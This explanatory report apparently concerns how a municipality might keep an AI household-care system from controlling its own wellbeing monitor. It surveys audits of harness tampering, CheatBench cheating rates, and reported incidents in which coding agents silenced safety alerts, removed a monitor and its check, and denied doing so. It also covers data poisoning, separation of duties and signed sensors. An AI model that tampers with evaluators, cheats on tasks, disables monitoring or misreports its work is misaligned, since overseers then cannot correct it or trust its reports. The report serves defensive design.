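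Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of five systems for changes of this kind. They classify each change in two ways. One is the job that the affected code does:

- execution, which runs a version of the agent
- evaluation, which turns its output into a score
- selection, which decides what versions to keep
- recording, which stores versions and results
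- propagation, which supplies material to later rounds

The other label identifies which of seven obligations the change breaks: a measurement must support the conclusion people draw from it, a record must match what it represents, the agent must follow the required procedure, the agent must stay within its permissions, protected files must remain intact, each result must be attributed to its true source, and no required item may be missing. If an agent scores 0.6 and the harness stores 1.0, the fault is in recording, and the broken obligation is that a record must match what it represents. An auditor can assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the change, without knowing what the agent intended.

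To choose an auditor, Wang and colleagues tested models on tampered edits that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had inserted into real harness changes. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a harmless edit for the same place and apparent purpose, so that an auditor couldn't score well just by recognising the model's style. When the researchers pointed to an edit and asked whether it was tampering, Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% correct. Finding the tampered edits unaided was harder, and the eight general-purpose models found between 25% and 87% of them. For the real records, the researchers used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which had found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

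| System | What it does | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs new agents from an archive of earlier ones | 84.6% | 1.12 | Records too incomplete to trace |
| HyperAgents | Improves agents together with the method that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | Breeds coding agents from a pool | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
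| ScientistOne | Does automated research and edits its own workspace | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Searches for better workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These rates come from one AI auditor, whose errors could make them too high or too low. Its 6.3% false-positive rate applies to each harmless edit, and a round may contain many edits. If a clean round had ten, and the auditor misjudged each one independently at that rate, it would report tampering in 48% of clean rounds. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms than the harmless edits the researchers inserted, which they designed to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the tampered edits, so the rates could be too low. A finding of tampering does not imply dishonesty, since a careless programmer can also drop a required test case.

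The last column of the table is most relevant to monitors that an AI system maintains over years. In HyperAgents and DGM, some faults from the first ten rounds remained after 80 to 100 rounds. Each version starts as a copy of its parent, so a fault stays until a later edit removes it. If each generation adds $q$ new faults on average, and each fault has a chance $r$ of being repaired per generation, the number of faults settles at $q/r$. With one new fault every five generations and a 4% chance of repair, that is $0.2/0.04 = 5$ faults.

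Selection can make repairs even rarer. If a fault inflates the score, a version that corrects it will appear to perform worse than its parent, so the system will tend to discard that version. But some of the faults may not have affected the score, and persisted only because nobody was looking for them.

The household system could go wrong in the same way through a routine update. Suppose in January it updates the software that combines survey answers, and the new version ignores residents who answer "don't know". Every later version keeps the change. An inspector who compares June's software with May's won't find it, because both versions contain it. She needs to compare June's software with a version that people approved before the system began maintaining the software.

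She would also need to look beyond the evaluator. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings were in evaluation code, but the largest share that Wang and colleagues report was in recording for DGM (30%) and in execution for ADAS (42%).

### CheatBench

Self-improving agents are supposed to rewrite their own code, which makes it hard to tell overreach from clumsiness. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, set up tasks in which the difference was clearer. Each task combines an expectation of honest work, a clue that leads to a way of cheating, and a definition of what counts as cheating. Noticing the clue does not count. In one task, an agent must use the contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken. The photograph's metadata points to another file that contains the coordinates, and opening that file counts as cheating.

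The ten categories are mathematical research, visual tasks, creative writing, drawing, menial computation, biology, office work, board games, sycophancy and software engineering. For sycophancy, the researchers measured how far an agent shifted its probability estimates towards the user's opinions or interests. The overall figure gives each category equal weight.

| Agent | Developer | Overall | Mathematical research | Office work | Software engineering |
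|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 70% | 75% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
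| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

A model's avoidance of cheating on one kind of task does not reliably predict that it will avoid cheating on another. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on the software tasks but always cheated on the office tasks. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission because using it would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened the file in its next action.

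Most of the counted acts involve reading a planted answer, so the rates do not measure how often agents alter a scorer. Reading can still compromise a monitor. In the drawing task, the forbidden file contains the criteria the judges supposedly use. A household system that had read its evaluator's criteria could stage scenes to meet them without altering the cameras or any other device.

Several tasks also made it impossible to succeed honestly: the checker for one visual puzzle rejects the correct count, the protein checker accepts only planted sequences, and every valid drawing stays in sixth place. The rates therefore describe agents whose honest attempts keep failing. They are a poor estimate of ordinary behaviour, but a fair analogy for households that the system cannot help, such as the widow's. A low rate is also weak reassurance because, as Phan and colleagues point out, it covers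 only the opportunities they planted.

#### Wording, software and permissions

Small changes in framing had large effects on agents' behavior. In a chess task from an earlier evaluation, the agent could consult a chess engine that it was not supposed to use. The original instructions said the aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to "other players", GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the engine fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with twenty games in each condition.

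Phan and colleagues also added a sentence telling agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work. GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47.4% to 4.2% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 16.3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. A municipality should include such a sentence in its instructions, but it could not rely on it without testing the particular system. Phan and colleagues left explicit prohibitions out of most tasks because nobody can list every dishonest way to do a job, and because an agent could infer from a prohibition that someone may be checking.

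Agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they expressed suspicion of a test, compared with 62.3% of the others. This may be because an agent that has found the bait has both more reason to suspect a test and more opportunity to cheat.

The cheating rate also depended on the surrounding software. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general one, averaged over the nine categories other than sycophancy. The municipality would need to test the system as installed, and again after any major change to the software around it.

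Of the factors studied, permissions bear most directly on who should control a monitor, but there is little evidence about them. Phan and colleagues say that tool permissions affect their measurements, but that file and network permissions still need investigation. Every planted answer was somewhere the agent could reach. Without access, an agent could not have opened it, but it is unknown how often an agent facing a locked file would do the work honestly and how often it would look for another way in.

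### What a score rewards in practice

Tests can contain shortcuts even when no one has planted a clue. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in 2,385 records of agents taking 15 existing benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each record, the researchers checked whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting score overstated the ability the test was meant to measure. An agent that opened a hidden answer file but ignored it did not count as a positive case.

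An AI judge made the initial decisions, and the researchers checked its evidence against the records. On 53 hand-labelled records, 94% of the cases the judge flagged were genuine, and it caught 76% of the genuine cases. It found misleading scores in 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a test of scientific reasoning, mostly because agents had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, which tests research and engineering, it found misleading scores in 24 of 36 records. The rate was at most 21.7% in every other group and zero in five of them. Some groups contained only records the researchers had already picked out as suspicious, so an overall average would mean little.

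Five cases had a comparable score for the same task without the shortcut. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00. The largest gap came from a test whose broken scorer gave full marks to an empty submission. In another case, the order in which a test listed its variables gave away much of the answer, and a program that exploited the order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The program looked legitimate to anyone who didn't know how the test had generated its data.

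Shao and colleagues conclude that every available action that can raise the score is part of the effective task, regardless of the written instructions. Many of the agents had used ordinary actions such as searching, reading a file or saving a result for later. The same reasoning applies to the household system. If it is allowed to reschedule surveys, and residents give higher ratings the day after a grocery delivery, the municipality is partly rewarding it for choosing the survey day. The system could do this without breaking any rule, and residents' answers would still be sincere.

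Before installing a monitor, the municipality can use this approach to list the risks. It can go through the system's permissions and ask whether using each one could raise the score without helping anyone, rather than asking whether the system is honest. The list would need revision, because Shao and colleagues warn that a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

### The OpenAI incidents of October 2026

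On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems it uses to catch misbehaviour by its own models. The disclosure was a post on the company's Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Both agents were doing routine engineering for OpenAI staff, not taking a test of their honesty.

The most detailed account is Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was preparing evaluation tasks for a researcher, who had told it not to post messages in the company's chat application. The agent suppressed automatic safety alerts, so the monitor kept recording its findings but nobody received a warning. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

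On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed the safety monitor while copying part of one program into another. In the same job, it reversed the automated check meant to ensure the monitor was present. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it.

OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, and no safeguard automatically stopped either run. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. In those cases, it could still observe the agent but not the software the agent had launched.

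#### Two explanations

One explanation is that the agents followed their instructions too literally. An agent can read an order to send no messages as covering automatic alerts, and an order to copy a program as an order to leave out a monitor that the original lacked. OpenAI's description partly supports this. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, in The Straits Times, quotes the company's statement that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards.

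The other explanation is that the models have some tendency to avoid monitoring and look for instructions that would justify it. Help Net Security's account makes this hard to dismiss. The Sol agent at first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover safety alerts, and a subagent agreed and warned against silencing them, but the Sol agent then changed its mind. The Astra agent had been told by another agent never to disable the monitor, but passed the job on with a looser requirement. Literal obedience also does not explain a false answer to a direct question, though the agent may have been mistaken about its own work rather than lying.

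Two incidents cannot show whether agents treat monitors differently from other software, partly because minor mistakes, such as misreading an instruction and deleting a harmless logging tool, go unreported. Researchers need to compare these incidents with how often the same agents misread similar instructions about other parts of a program. OpenAI plans paired evaluations, which could provide that comparison. It also plans to rerun the agents from the same point many times and to examine the models' internal activity. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company is still weighing both explanations. OpenAI says, "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

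OpenAI had earlier reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The October incident is consistent with that result, since a lower rate still leaves some cases. But monitors produce these counts, so if agents can switch off monitors in everyday work, a falling count there could mean either better behaviour or fewer working monitors.

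OpenAI has since instructed the automated reviewer that checks its coding agents to look specifically for attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer's existing instructions to block attempts to get around security measures had not been enough. OpenAI also plans to require a documented safety argument about monitoring for every category of work and to shut down any work that does not meet the requirement.

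The remedy depends partly on why the agents altered the monitor. Clearer instructions and better training may solve most of the problem if the agents misread their instructions. But if they tend to avoid monitoring, clearer instructions may only lead them to find other justifications. Taking away their permission to alter the monitor would help in both cases.

### From software to households

None of the systems in these studies and incidents was caring for people, so there was no case where a false camera feed or record hid that a resident was sick or had gone without medicine. The closest example of an auditor checking real-world results is in Roger and colleagues' fictional stories about bank accounts.

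The evidence applies best to the parts of a wellbeing monitor that are software. Transmission, storage, the evaluator and the monthly report are all programs or data, and someone has to update them. OpenAI's agents reached their monitors while doing this kind of work, without breaking in. The household system could do the same without planning to deceive anyone. If told to send residents fewer notifications, it might silence the alarm that alerts a nurse when someone has not got out of bed.

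The evidence is weaker for tampering with the sensors or the scene they record. An agent can easily change a line of code in a second, but to refill a shelf for the camera it must send somebody with groceries, who may notice the bare cupboards. Physical tampering is slower and more people see it, so the rates in CheatBench or in the harness audit should not be read as estimates for kitchens.

However, detection is easier in software. Wang and colleagues could compare each version of a harness with the one before, and OpenAI could establish afterwards what its agents had considered and done. The municipality has no earlier version of household 212 to compare with the present one. If the household's alarm goes silent in March and the municipality has only the monitor's own records, it may not learn of the change until a relative calls.

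## Separation of duties between building, running, reading and judging

The municipality could learn about a silent alarm much sooner if the household system did not control the alarm, its log and the list of people it alerts. Accountants and computer scientists worked out rules for dividing control in this way long before wellbeing monitors existed, to stop clerks from stealing and programmers from reading secret files. Most of those rules also apply to wellbeing monitors.

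### The classical principles

Opening a bank's safe-deposit box takes two keys. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. If a repair firm and a records office must both approve a change to the zero point of a home medical sensor, the repair firm cannot change it alone, whether by mistake or on purpose.

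Requiring two keys helps only if no one party can get both. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara has any way to reach a particular file. To answer, an administrator must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may edit that list, and so on. The household system might lack permission to edit stored readings but manage the staff accounts, in which case it could create an account with that permission. The municipality has to keep checking who controls each permission until it reaches someone the system cannot overrule.

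Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a US Air Force problem: people with different security clearances needed to share one computer. The threat was a user who had every right to be on the machine and tried to take more than his share. This describes the household system better than a burglar would. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It has to meet three requirements:

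- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every request, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A household system could grant itself any permission if it could update the reference monitor, and could act without permission if it could bypass the monitor during repairs. The requirement that the monitor be small enough to certify is the easiest to neglect. Anderson considered a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large for anyone to certify. Hiring experts to break in could not replace certification. Every known attempt on systems of that period had succeeded, and a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

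A reference monitor controls requests inside a computer. It can stop the household system from overwriting the readings of the woman with the heart condition, but it can't verify that she is the one wearing the device. Anderson leaves identification, physical protection and the security of communication lines to other measures.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson adapted bookkeeping practices to computers. In their model, people may change protected data only through certified procedures, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. A clerk can post an invoice but cannot change a balance directly in the ledger. For the households, a technician who finds a badly calibrated sensor would use a correction procedure that keeps the original readings. Someone who never repairs sensors would certify that procedure beforehand.

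Fixed roles can waste staff, so some offices let a clerk both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, provided she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared. Clark and Wilson thought such a rule very difficult to enforce, but Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, replied that computers could enforce it efficiently. They described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but met neither the Clark and Wilson rules nor the US government's security criteria. A municipality should therefore ask what each party could falsify alone, as well as which standard a product meets. It could also let the same technicians repair sensors in one district and check repairs in another.

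### Dividing the work for 1,000 households

The household system should hold none of the monitoring duties, because the municipality wants to judge its work. It still needs some readings to do its job. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program gets only the permissions its task requires, so the system can have a read-only copy of those readings.

Duties also need to be divided among the outside organisations, since a contractor may want to hide its own mistakes. Each row below lists two duties that no single organisation should hold together.

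| Duty | Who holds it | Must not also | False result the pair would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: choose devices, coverage and survey questions | A care-standards office | Judge | Lonely households score well because the survey never asks about loneliness |
| Install: fit the devices in each home | A technical firm | Design | A blind spot in the home matches a blind spot in the plan |
| Operate: run the collection each day | A second contractor | Repair | A deliberate gap appears in the log as a broken device |
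| Repair: replace, update and recalibrate devices | The technical firm | Store | A wrong calibration looks as if it had always been there |
| Store: keep the readings and their history | A public records office | Operate | Invented readings have no second copy to contradict them |
| Read: receive the results and act on them | The municipality | Judge | A failing service passes, so nobody has to pay to improve it |
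| Judge: turn readings into scores | A panel of outside assessors, using an evaluator it trained | Store | Old readings change to fit a score that is already public |

The six organisations in the table could become four if the municipality took over design and operation as well as reading. At least three are needed, because operation, repair and storage must be kept separate. Four is probably the practical minimum, since a firm that repairs sensors is unlikely to be good at judging how people live. The municipality also pays the assessors, which puts some pressure on their independence even when the duties are properly divided.

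Two organisations can still collude under this arrangement, but a dishonest operator needs help from somebody in the records office, who can refuse or report the request. A careless operator is easier to catch. If it loses March's readings for 40 households and fills the gap with February's, the records office will have no readings from those households that arrived in March, and anyone who compares the two sets of records can see the discrepancy.

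Someone must also decide how the report treats missing readings. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems refuse access unless somebody has granted it, because people soon notice a wrongful refusal but may never notice a wrongful permission. The same reasoning suggests treating a missing reading as a bad one. If each of the 80 silent households in the earlier example counts as zero until somebody visits, the reported average falls from 83.8 to 77.1, and the system gains nothing from a broken camera. A resident who turns off a camera for privacy would also count as zero, so missing readings should lead to a visit and no penalty for the resident.

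### Evidence from police cameras

Police departments have tested what happens when the people being observed decide when to record. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten trials that involved 2,122 officers and randomly assigned 4,915 shifts to cameras or no cameras. During shifts with cameras, officers had to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left the car, and to tell people they were recording.

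Across all ten trials, cameras made no significant difference to how often officers used force, but results differed widely between sites. At three sites, officers followed the rules and had no choice over recording, and the rate of force was 37% lower on camera shifts. At three others, officers left the cameras off during control shifts but chose when to record on camera shifts, and the rate was 71% higher on camera shifts. At the remaining four, officers used their discretion in both kinds of shift, and the cameras had no measurable effect.

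The comparison between these groups is a subgroup analysis. The researchers randomly assigned cameras to shifts within each site, but they did not randomly assign which departments let officers choose. Those departments may have had weaker supervision or more violent districts. With only three sites in each of the two contrasting groups, one unusual department could strongly affect the comparison. The researchers set their criteria for dividing the sites in advance, which makes it less likely that they drew the groups to produce a striking result.

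Ariel and colleagues do not know why force rose. They suggest that officers switched cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent, and that this may have angered the suspect further. The officers also wrote the reports of force themselves, and an officer with video of a struggle has more reason to report it. Better reporting could therefore explain part of the 71% increase, but not the 37% decrease, because it would also have raised the reported rate at the sites where force fell.

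The trials measured the use of force, not whether selective footage misled anyone, so they are only indirect evidence about a wellbeing monitor. They do support setting the recording rules in advance. The police protocol allowed exceptions, such as serious sexual violence cases and meetings with informants, but the departments had agreed on these before the trial. The municipality could do the same by letting residents switch off cameras in their own homes, logging each interruption with the records office, and giving the household system no way to switch the cameras off.

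### Evidence from nursing homes

Nursing homes are a closer parallel, because the organisation that looks after people also records how they fare. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, publishes quality ratings for nursing homes on a website now called Care Compare. *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) questioned the website's accuracy because the homes supply the clinical data behind many of the ratings.

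Researchers compared nursing homes' reports with Medicare's billing records. According to UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website*, Sanghavi started with nearly 88.7 million admissions claims from 2011 to 2015 and narrowed them to claims for residents who went to hospital after a major-injury fall in a nursing home. She chose falls because they are easier to identify and record than infections or pressure ulcers, so honest disagreement over the diagnosis should account for few of the omissions. AHRQ PSNet's *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, a US government summary of the research, reports that the homes substantially underreported these falls.

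The health department's inspector general later did a similar check and found that the problem had persisted. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared the homes' assessments with hospital claims. The homes did not report nearly 18,400 of about 42,000 such falls between July 2022 and June 2023, according to LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), a long-term care advocacy group's newsletter. Home health agencies had done worse, failing to accurately report 55% of such falls among their patients, according to a 2023 HHS OIG finding cited in the office's later presentation (HHS OIG, 2026).

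Nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that investigators found. HHS OIG concludes that low rates on Care Compare probably reflect missing reports rather than safer care. Suppose one home has 10 serious falls and reports 8, while another of the same size has 15 and reports 5. The second home will look safer on the website, and a family that trusts the website will choose it. McKnight's, which covers the long-term care industry, reported that homes with low reporting rates for pressure ulcers also tended to have lower published ulcer rates and higher overall ratings.

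These comparisons do not prove that anyone lied. A busy nurse may forget to enter a fall, and homes more often failed to report falls by residents on short stays. But homes also have a reason to leave falls out, since reporting them lowers their scores. Either way, families choosing a home see a fall rate that is too low. The share of unreported falls ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, which suggests that better reporting is possible (LTCCC).

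Investigators caught the omissions because hospitals had written a second record for a different purpose. A hospital that treats a broken hip wants payment and has no stake in the nursing home's rating. But the check works only for injuries treated at a hospital. If a home treats an injured resident itself and doesn't report the fall, neither record includes it. Sanghavi told McKnight's that Medicare's administrators should still rely heavily on claims data they already have, because investigations and inspections are costly at scale. The administrators accepted HHS OIG's recommendation to make the fall data complete and accurate, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

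The municipality could likewise compare the household scores with hospital admissions and ambulance calls. Pharmacy records would be less useful, because the household system dispenses the medicine. Whenever the system takes over another service, the municipality loses a record that somebody else would have kept.

#### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York combined duties that the table separates. It held its clients' assets and also produced the statements that reported their performance. For years those statements listed trades the firm had never made. Harry Markopolos, an outside financial analyst, repeatedly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the returns could not be genuine. The fraud cost clients billions of dollars and lasted until late 2008, when they asked to withdraw more money than the firm had.

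In 2009 the commission tightened its custody rule. Many advisers with control over clients' assets now need a surprise examination each year by an independent accountant, who checks that the assets exist. An adviser that holds the assets itself, or through a related company, also needs an outside accountant's report on its controls. The commission still let advisers keep custody, accepting that the duties would sometimes stay together, but added an outside check on the assets. This costs less than full separation but depends on the accountant doing the job well.

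### What still connects separate organisations

Six bodies that look independent on an organisation chart may all depend on the same software. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one can carry information or influence between them. If the operating contractor and the records office store their copies of a reading with the same cloud provider, an administrator there may be able to alter both copies in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

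A shared supplier can undo most of the benefit of using two contractors. Suppose each contractor's software has a 5% chance of containing a fault that hides households in trouble. If the faults are independent, both programs have one with probability $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$. Now suppose both contractors buy a component with a 2% chance of such a fault, and the rest of each program has an independent chance $x$ that keeps its total at 5%. Then

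$$1-(1-0.02)(1-x)=0.05, \qquad x\approx 0.031,$$

and the chance that both programs fail becomes

$$0.02+0.98x^2\approx 2.1\%.$$

That is more than eight times the figure for independent faults, although each program is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Separate contracts and staff do not prevent it, so the municipality needs a list of the components each contractor uses.

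Repairs also connect organisations, in ways that are easier to miss. Anderson warned that when a manufacturer maintains a system's software, the buyer cannot guarantee that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls. A sensor manufacturer that sends a monthly update to 1,000 homes has more power over the readings than the local repair firm, yet the municipality may never have thought of it as holding a duty. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend applying the same checks during maintenance and recovery as in normal operation. In practice, the records office would keep the previous version of the software, and somebody outside the manufacturer would compare each update with it before any home received the update.

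That comparison is also limited by the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed that a compiler can add a hidden flaw to the programs it produces, including new versions of itself, while their source code looks clean. Anderson had already asked for compilers that were certified free of trap doors, or whose output people could check independently.

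### Whether an independent builder still exists

The same AI model may now write software for several of the organisations in the table. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude models wrote over 80% of the code that the company accepted into its own programs in May 2026. If the builders of monitors work in a similar way, a municipality could hire separate firms to run its household system and to build the monitor, and still get code from the same model in both.

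The figure comes from Anthropic's measurement of its own work. Anthropic develops the model and has every reason to use it heavily, whereas a small maker of medical sensors may write far more of its code by hand. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do or who checked it. An engineer can keep real control without typing any of a program if she specifies it and reads every line before accepting it, but she has very little control if she approves 50 changes an hour.

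Copies of the same model can make the same mistake without conspiring. If a model tends to drop survey answers of "don't know", it may do so both when it writes the monitor and when it reviews the code. A second copy can still be a useful reviewer, like the subagent that objected to silencing OpenAI's safety alerts, but its warning helps only if somebody with authority over the code receives it.

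A flaw that somebody plants in the model could do more damage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a hostile government corrupting a popular coding model in 2028. Banks and government agencies unknowingly install the flawed software it writes. Researchers at the model's developer don't notice for nine months, and every system updated in that time is suspect. The scenario is hypothetical, but Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output.

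Choosing a monitor builder that uses another developer's model would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the two models may have trained on much of the same public code, and poisoned documents there could reach both. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which concentrates on detecting and blocking harmful behaviour while a model is in use, because nobody may ever be certain that the model is sound.

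For a wellbeing monitor, the most practical form of independence is probably a small core that people write and read. It could contain the list of who may change what and the program that adds new readings to the archive without overwriting old ones. This applies Anderson's requirement about size to a new purpose. An AI model could write the rest, such as the software that schedules surveys or draws charts, and assessors could test it on example households whose correct results they had worked out by hand. The part that decides who can alter the evidence would then still have an independent builder. The municipality should not assume that the whole monitor has one unless it has asked each contractor which model it uses.

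### What separation costs

Repairs will usually take longer under separation. The household system can detect a dead sensor at once and send someone the same day, while an outside firm needs a report, an appointment and perhaps a second approval. If each home has one failure a year and separation adds three days to each repair, the municipality loses 3,000 household-days of readings out of 365,000, or about 0.8%. That hardly affects an annual average, but someone could die during three extra days without a working fall alarm.

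Urgent devices therefore need a different rule. The household system could replace a fall alarm immediately, as long as the old device goes to the records office and the outside firm checks the new one within a few days. The sensors used only for scoring can wait for the outside firm. This exception lets the system reach some equipment by declaring an emergency, so somebody should count how often it does so and in which homes.

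Separation also duplicates skills and equipment. Two firms must understand the same sensors, and a third organisation must be able to tell when either is wrong. Anderson gives a rough idea of the expense from the Air Force, which was paying for separate computers, protected terminals and extra security clearances because its machines could not safely share work. Secure sharing might have cut the cost of running its classified systems by 20 to 40%. A municipality's costs would differ, but a small one would have fewer households to share them and might do better to share a records office and assessors with its neighbours.

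Elaborate procedures can also undermine the separation they are meant to enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be so easy to use that people would apply it correctly out of habit. A technician who has to wait two hours for a colleague's approval, with a frightened resident beside her, will eventually borrow the colleague's password. She can then make the request and approve it herself, while the log records two people.

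The most serious harm may be to the residents, because taking the monitor away from the household system gives somebody else a view into 1,000 homes. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a smaller version of this problem in a warehouse, where stock reports also reveal how well the manager is doing his job. They suggest that only people with a legitimate reason to judge his work should see those reports. The household recordings are far more intimate, and an official could use them for purposes unrelated to care, such as looking for grounds to cut somebody's benefits.

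Recording can also change behaviour for the worse. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews research on crime prevention, reports that assaults on officers in the body-camera trials were 14% higher per 1,000 arrests when cameras were present. That finding comes from confrontations with police, so it is weak evidence about kitchens, but it is a reason to test a monitor in a few homes before installing it in all of them.

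Dividing the duties can limit surveillance as well as falsification. The records office could keep encrypted recordings that it cannot watch. The assessors could see recordings without names, and the municipality could see names and scores without recordings. Connecting a name to a recording would then take two organisations, though an assessor may still recognise a neighbour's face or living room. The organisations could also require a "prescript", Saltzer and Schroeder's term for a rule that somebody must follow before gaining access, such as writing down why they need it.

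Residents should also be able to read their own records. This gives nobody new power over them, and they know things about their lives that no contractor can check from an office. The woman with the heart condition would know that she had spent those two days in bed, even if her record showed otherwise.

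## Trusted hardware: signed sensors, seals and attestation

Trusted hardware is designed to prevent people from altering a device or its data, or to ensure that alterations leave evidence. If the woman with the heart condition finds two days of walking in her record, this hardware can help establish whether her wearable device recorded them or someone altered the readings later.

### From the kitchen to the evaluator

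When the kitchen camera in household 212 takes a picture, light passes through the lens onto an image sensor, which turns it into several million numbers. Anyone who handles the picture after that could change some of those numbers without leaving a visible trace.

A chip in the camera calculates a hash of each picture, a short number that a fixed procedure derives from the data. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another picture with the same hash. The camera then writes a record containing the picture's hash, the time, a counter that goes up by one with every record, and the hash of the previous record, so the records form a hash chain.

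Next, the chip signs the record. It holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and uses it to calculate a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If $r_n$ stands for the contents of record $n$ apart from the previous hash, $H$ for the hash procedure and $k$ for the private key, the chip calculates

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1}), \qquad \sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}_k(h_n).$$

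The records office, which stores the readings, also needs to know what software the camera was running, because altered software could have the chip sign an old picture as if it were new. The office can check this with an attestation, a signed statement by a device about which software it is running. When the camera starts up, the chip hashes each program before it runs and stores the hashes where later programs cannot overwrite them. The office sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The office then compares the hashes with those of the version that outside assessors approved.

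Before the evaluator scores the picture, a program at the records office checks the signature, the sequence of records and the attestation. The table has three records from one afternoon. Its hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Counter | Time | Picture | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 12:00 | Empty kitchen | 7c1e | a93f |
| 42 | 13:00 | Empty kitchen | a93f | 5d20 |
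| 43 | 14:00 | Empty kitchen | 5d20 | e8b4 |

If somebody deletes record 42, the counter jumps from 41 to 43, and record 43 refers to a hash, 5d20, that no remaining record has. Renumbering record 43 would change its contents and invalidate its signature. If somebody replaces the picture in record 42, the new picture does not match the old picture's hash. Correcting that hash invalidates the signature on record 42 and breaks the link to record 43.

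The chain does not expose every loss. If record 43 is deleted, records 41 and 42 still form a valid chain, because no later record refers to the missing one. The records office will notice only if it already has the hash e8b4, so the camera should send out each hash as soon as it calculates it. A camera without power makes no records, and its counter continues from 43 when it restarts, so the gap appears only in the recorded times.

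Those times are only as accurate as the camera's clock, but the records office can check them. For example, the office could issue a new random number every hour, and the camera could include the latest one in each record. If a record contains the number from 14:00 and arrives at 14:02, the chip must have signed it within those two minutes, whatever the clock showed.

Signing pictures still allows some privacy. The chain depends on the pictures' hashes, so the records office can erase a picture at a resident's request and still verify the rest. Blurring a face after the camera signs the picture would invalidate the record, so the camera has to do any blurring before it signs, using software that the attestation covers.

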